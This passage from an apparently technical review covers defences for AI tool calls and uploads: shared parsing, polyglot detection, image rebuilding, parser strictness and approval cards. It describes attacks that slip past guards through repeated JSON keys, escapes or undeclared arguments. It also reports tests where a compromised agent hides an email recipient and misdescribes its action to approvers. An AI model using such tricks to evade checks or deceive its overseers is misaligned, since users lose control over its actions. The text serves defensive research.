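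The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the seal, repeated keys and escapes inserted after the guard's check worked on five of six executors. When the shared parse kept arguments that the approved schema didn't declare, 48 of the 7,412 inputs got through. In 154 calls, models had copied an attacker's keys or escaped file name into JSON text inside an argument, and all of these calls got through when the shared parse left that text unparsed.

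### Where the shared parse stops

The design requires the operator to mark which text arguments contain JSON. None of the public schemas in the study includes these marks, so someone has to add them by reading the tool descriptions. The tested version also doesn't check types, can't handle schemas that allow alternatives, and has to wait for a streamed call to finish. Anyone who steals the secret key can seal any call, and an attacker can resend an old sealed call within its time limit unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has run.

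A shared parse doesn't control how a shell interprets a command either, so commands still need the separate argument lists and sandboxes described earlier.

Dropping undeclared arguments also has a drawback. If the library added a "large print" option while the guard still had the old schema, the shared parse would remove the option and renew the ordinary edition without reporting an error. ASU, the approval gateway described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), instead denies any call with an unknown argument. Denial seems the better default for actions with serious consequences, because the user at least learns that something went wrong.

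Refusing undeclared arguments also works without the rest of the shared parse. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz changed the approved schemas to forbid them, the guard refused all 207 calls that carried the malicious server's added argument. This takes one setting per schema, but none of the 5,778 public tools they surveyed used it.

The zeros in the table come from researchers who built both the attacks and the defence. The defence's design is more convincing than these results, because an executor that never receives the original bytes can't read them differently. The results still help find mistakes in the design, as the tests with parts of the defence missing showed.

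### Detecting polyglot uploads

A service can't always put file uploads through a shared parse, because the recipient may need a file that ordinary software can open. It can try to detect polyglots instead. In *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files*, Koch, Oesch and colleagues (2022) found that common identification tools detected polyglots unreliably, while the paper's two best machine-learning models caught about 95% of those in a test set.

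In a later study, Koch and colleagues modelled their test files on polyglots that criminals and spies had used. They trained a neural network called PolyConv on the raw bytes of more than a million files. It achieved an F1 score of 99.20% at telling polyglots from ordinary files, compared with 93.32% for the best of five existing tools. A second version, which names every format in a file, scored 99.47%, compared with 83.74% for the best existing tool. A service can use those names to send the file to a scanner for each format.

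PolyConv's F1 score of 99.20% is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would have scored about 97.7%. Almost every upload to a real website is an ordinary file, and the F1 score gives little idea of how many of those PolyConv would wrongly flag. Koch and colleagues warn that PolyConv may not recognise formats missing from its training data, such as Microsoft Office files. An attacker could also hide the second file in a very large file, past the part that the network reads.

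Detectors for ordinary file types have improved too. *Magika* (2024) reports an average F1 score of 99% for the detector that Gmail uses. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) compares only against Magika, because Magika had beaten the other tools by a wide margin. But a high score on files with one correct type doesn't show that a detector would notice a second type.

### Rebuilding images

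In content disarm and reconstruction, the service extracts the content it wants from every upload and writes it to a new file, so it doesn't need to detect which uploads are polyglots. Koch and colleagues built ImSan, an image tool that opens the picture with the Pillow library and saves only what is needed to display it. This removes anything before or after the picture, or inside its comments.

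The researchers checked a random sample of 392 image polyglots by hand and found that ImSan had cleaned all of them, so its failure rate on similar files is probably below 0.8%. A set of hand-written detection rules found only 82% of image polyglots. ImSan still has to open the dangerous file with Pillow, which has had security flaws, so the researchers advise running ImSan in isolation.

Rebuilding loses whatever the tool doesn't copy. For a photograph, this can include the date, location, copyright notice and orientation setting. Saving a JPEG again can also reduce its quality, and a digital signature on the original file won't match the new one. These losses hardly matter for a profile picture but could matter a great deal for court evidence. More flexible formats can lose more. A rebuilt PDF, for example, might no longer have working forms or a text layer for screen readers.

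A rebuilt image also still contains the same picture. If shrinking the original would reveal hidden text, shrinking the copy will too.

### Should a parser reject anything doubtful?

The LangSec approach is to reject any input that falls outside a formal grammar before a program acts on it. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to vulnerabilities published in the summer of 2020. One of them, Psychic Paper, affected the lists of permissions attached to iPhone apps. Apple's system used at least four XML parsers, and three of them handled a malformed comment differently. An app could use such a comment to give itself permissions it shouldn't have had. If all the parsers had followed one grammar and rejected the malformed comment, their readings would not have differed.

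A strict JSON parser has to reject more than the standard grammar does, because the grammar allows repeated keys. In the tool-call study, Go's newer JSON package rejected all 22 repeated and disguised keys when it was also set to forbid unknown fields.

The strict rule sometimes rejects legitimate documents. In another of the 2020 cases, an attacker could change what a signed PDF displayed without invalidating its signature. A viewer could prevent this by rejecting any document changed after signing, but it would then also reject approved forms that people had filled in. Ali and colleagues also admit that developers had hardly adopted LangSec by 2021. They knew of no studies on how easy its tools are to use.

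#### The case for tolerance

The internet's early developers followed the opposite advice, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Much real-world data is malformed, and a strict program can't use it. A strict scanner may even be less safe than a lenient one. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) found that malformed PDFs made several parsers stop before the security analysis was complete, even though the malicious parts of the files still worked. The paper's own parser searches for each object in the file and corrects errors as it goes.

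Models, especially small ones, also produce malformed output. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) asked five models with fewer than two billion parameters for tool calls in JSON. Only 5 of the 1,000 responses were entirely valid JSON. A more tolerant parser that discarded the text around the JSON raised the best model's success rate to 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by current standards, so the result matters mainly for software that runs on small devices.

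Larger models can also break the format when the content is awkward. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent whose model wrote code inside a JSON string without escaping the quotation marks. The parser rejected the command, so the developers added a repair step that guesses which quotation mark ends the string. The paper doesn't report whether the agent then completed more tasks.

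A failed parse doesn't always call for a more tolerant parser. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran a coding model with a documented setup, and it scored 0.00 on a set of simple tool calls. Changing only the software around the model raised the score to 0.96. The instructions for writing calls and the parser that extracted them had used different formats. Replacing both recovered 196 of 200 calls, but replacing either one alone recovered none. The parser had correctly rejected what it received, but the server then reported, without an error, that the model had made no calls. A clear error message would have revealed the problem much sooner.

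Another model in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, called the wrong tool on 22 of 100 programming problems. Forcing its calls to match the schema reduced this to zero and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

#### Repairing without guessing twice

Tolerating malformed input is dangerous when two components repair it separately, since they may repair it differently. A single repair before the guard's check avoids this problem, provided that the executor receives the repaired version. The repair may still be wrong, but the guard will have checked the same version that the executor runs.

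It is safer to repair only input that has one possible correction. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used roughly this standard in a project on safer documents. According to *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022), the agency's experts counted a PDF as good if it was valid or if they could correct it unambiguously.

When a strict parser rejects a tool call, software can prompt the model for a new one, which isn't possible with an old PDF. Retrying takes time, but it means that a strict parser for tool calls needn't lose as much work as a strict PDF reader. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system that checks each call against its schema and reports any errors. It then repairs the call, using a language model if simpler methods fail, and checks the new version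 before running it. A November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) supports the same approach, clarifying that tools should return validation errors in a form that lets the model correct itself.

A standard can also specify how programs should handle bad input, so that programmers don't each invent their own way of tolerating it. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) gives the example of BGP, which internet providers use to exchange routes. BGP originally required a network to drop the whole connection after one malformed message. Many networks chose milder responses instead, so a later standard set a specific response for each kind of error.

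Thomson and Schinazi argue that silently tolerating mistakes causes more problems over time. If existing programs accept a mistake, new programs can make it too, and every later program has to accept it. They consider strictness most important in a protocol's early years. The internet standards board that published their document supported it broadly but not unanimously, because some people doubted that the advice applies everywhere.

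In AI systems, how strict a parser should be depends on who wrote the input. A service that accepts old documents from the public has to tolerate some errors. A tool call is newly generated by a program, and the model can generate it again, so there is little reason to accept an ambiguous one.

### Showing people what will run

A person can't catch a disagreement that the screen doesn't show. ASU addresses this by converting each call into a canonical record and building the approval card from that record. The user's phone signs a hash of the record, and the gateway runs the stored copy, so any different arguments the agent sends after approval have no effect.

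Kodathala and colleagues compared these cards with the usual arrangement, in which the agent describes its own action. In one test, a user wanted to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent added a hidden recipient and left it out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they had only the agent's description, and all refused when they had the card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks in the test, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card.

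The card also made them refuse 16% of harmless requests. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would be 2%.

The researchers also tested simulated users. When the agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a user who had only the agent's account, and 3% of the time against one who compared ASU's card with the task. But the card also has a box for the agent's explanation, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a user who believed whatever was in it. Removing the box reduced that to 5%. An approval screen should therefore leave out the agent's explanation, or at least keep it well away from the facts.

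Leaving out facts is also risky. In one comparison, a card with only the payee and the amount let through 20% of attacks, while the full card let through 6%. Even a good card is less effective when there are many requests. A compromised agent that kept asking succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against simulated human approvers, despite ASU's limits on repeated requests. No real people took part in any of these tests, so the figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often a person overlooks something.

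For documents and images, the equivalent is to show the extracted text or the shrunken picture, which would expose the image attacks described earlier. This helps less with a 100-page contract in which one word has changed, because few people would notice the change. It doesn't help if different software produces the preview and the model's input.

### What a small team can do

A small team that runs its guard and tools in one program can have them share a parse without seals or new standards. It can parse each complete call once, reject repeated keys and undeclared arguments, and return any error to the model. The guard, the tool, the confirmation screen and the log should all use the parsed call. For uploads, the team can rebuild every image and give the filter the exact text the model will receive after any cleaning. Each tool should also run with as few permissions as possible, because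 the other steps don't help when the guard's policy is wrong.

The confirmation can appear on the user's own computer. In the ASU tests, asking for approval on a separate phone added no measurable protection. But the attacker in those tests never controlled the computer's display, and a phone would be worth using if that is a realistic threat.

A team that connects to other companies' tool servers can send calls in canonical form, but only the servers' developers can make the servers check a seal. Tool authors would also need a standard way to mark arguments that contain JSON text.

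Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want MCP to require that every set of arguments have a single valid reading, with repeated keys rejected. This wouldn't require a change to JSON, a change Crockford considered impossible in 2013, because a protocol can accept a narrower set of messages than its format allows. MCP already has a similar rule for HTTP headers, which must match the message they accompany. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization* recommends that servers treat 42 and 42.0 as equal in this comparison.

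The header rule compares two copies of a value but doesn't specify how to parse the message itself, so the guard and the server could still interpret a repeated key differently. Most developers use one of MCP's main SDKs, so a stricter rule could reach them through an ordinary update. The stricter rule would also block older software that sends ambiguous calls. Thomson and Schinazi advise finding out who such a change would affect before making it, and giving them time to adapt.
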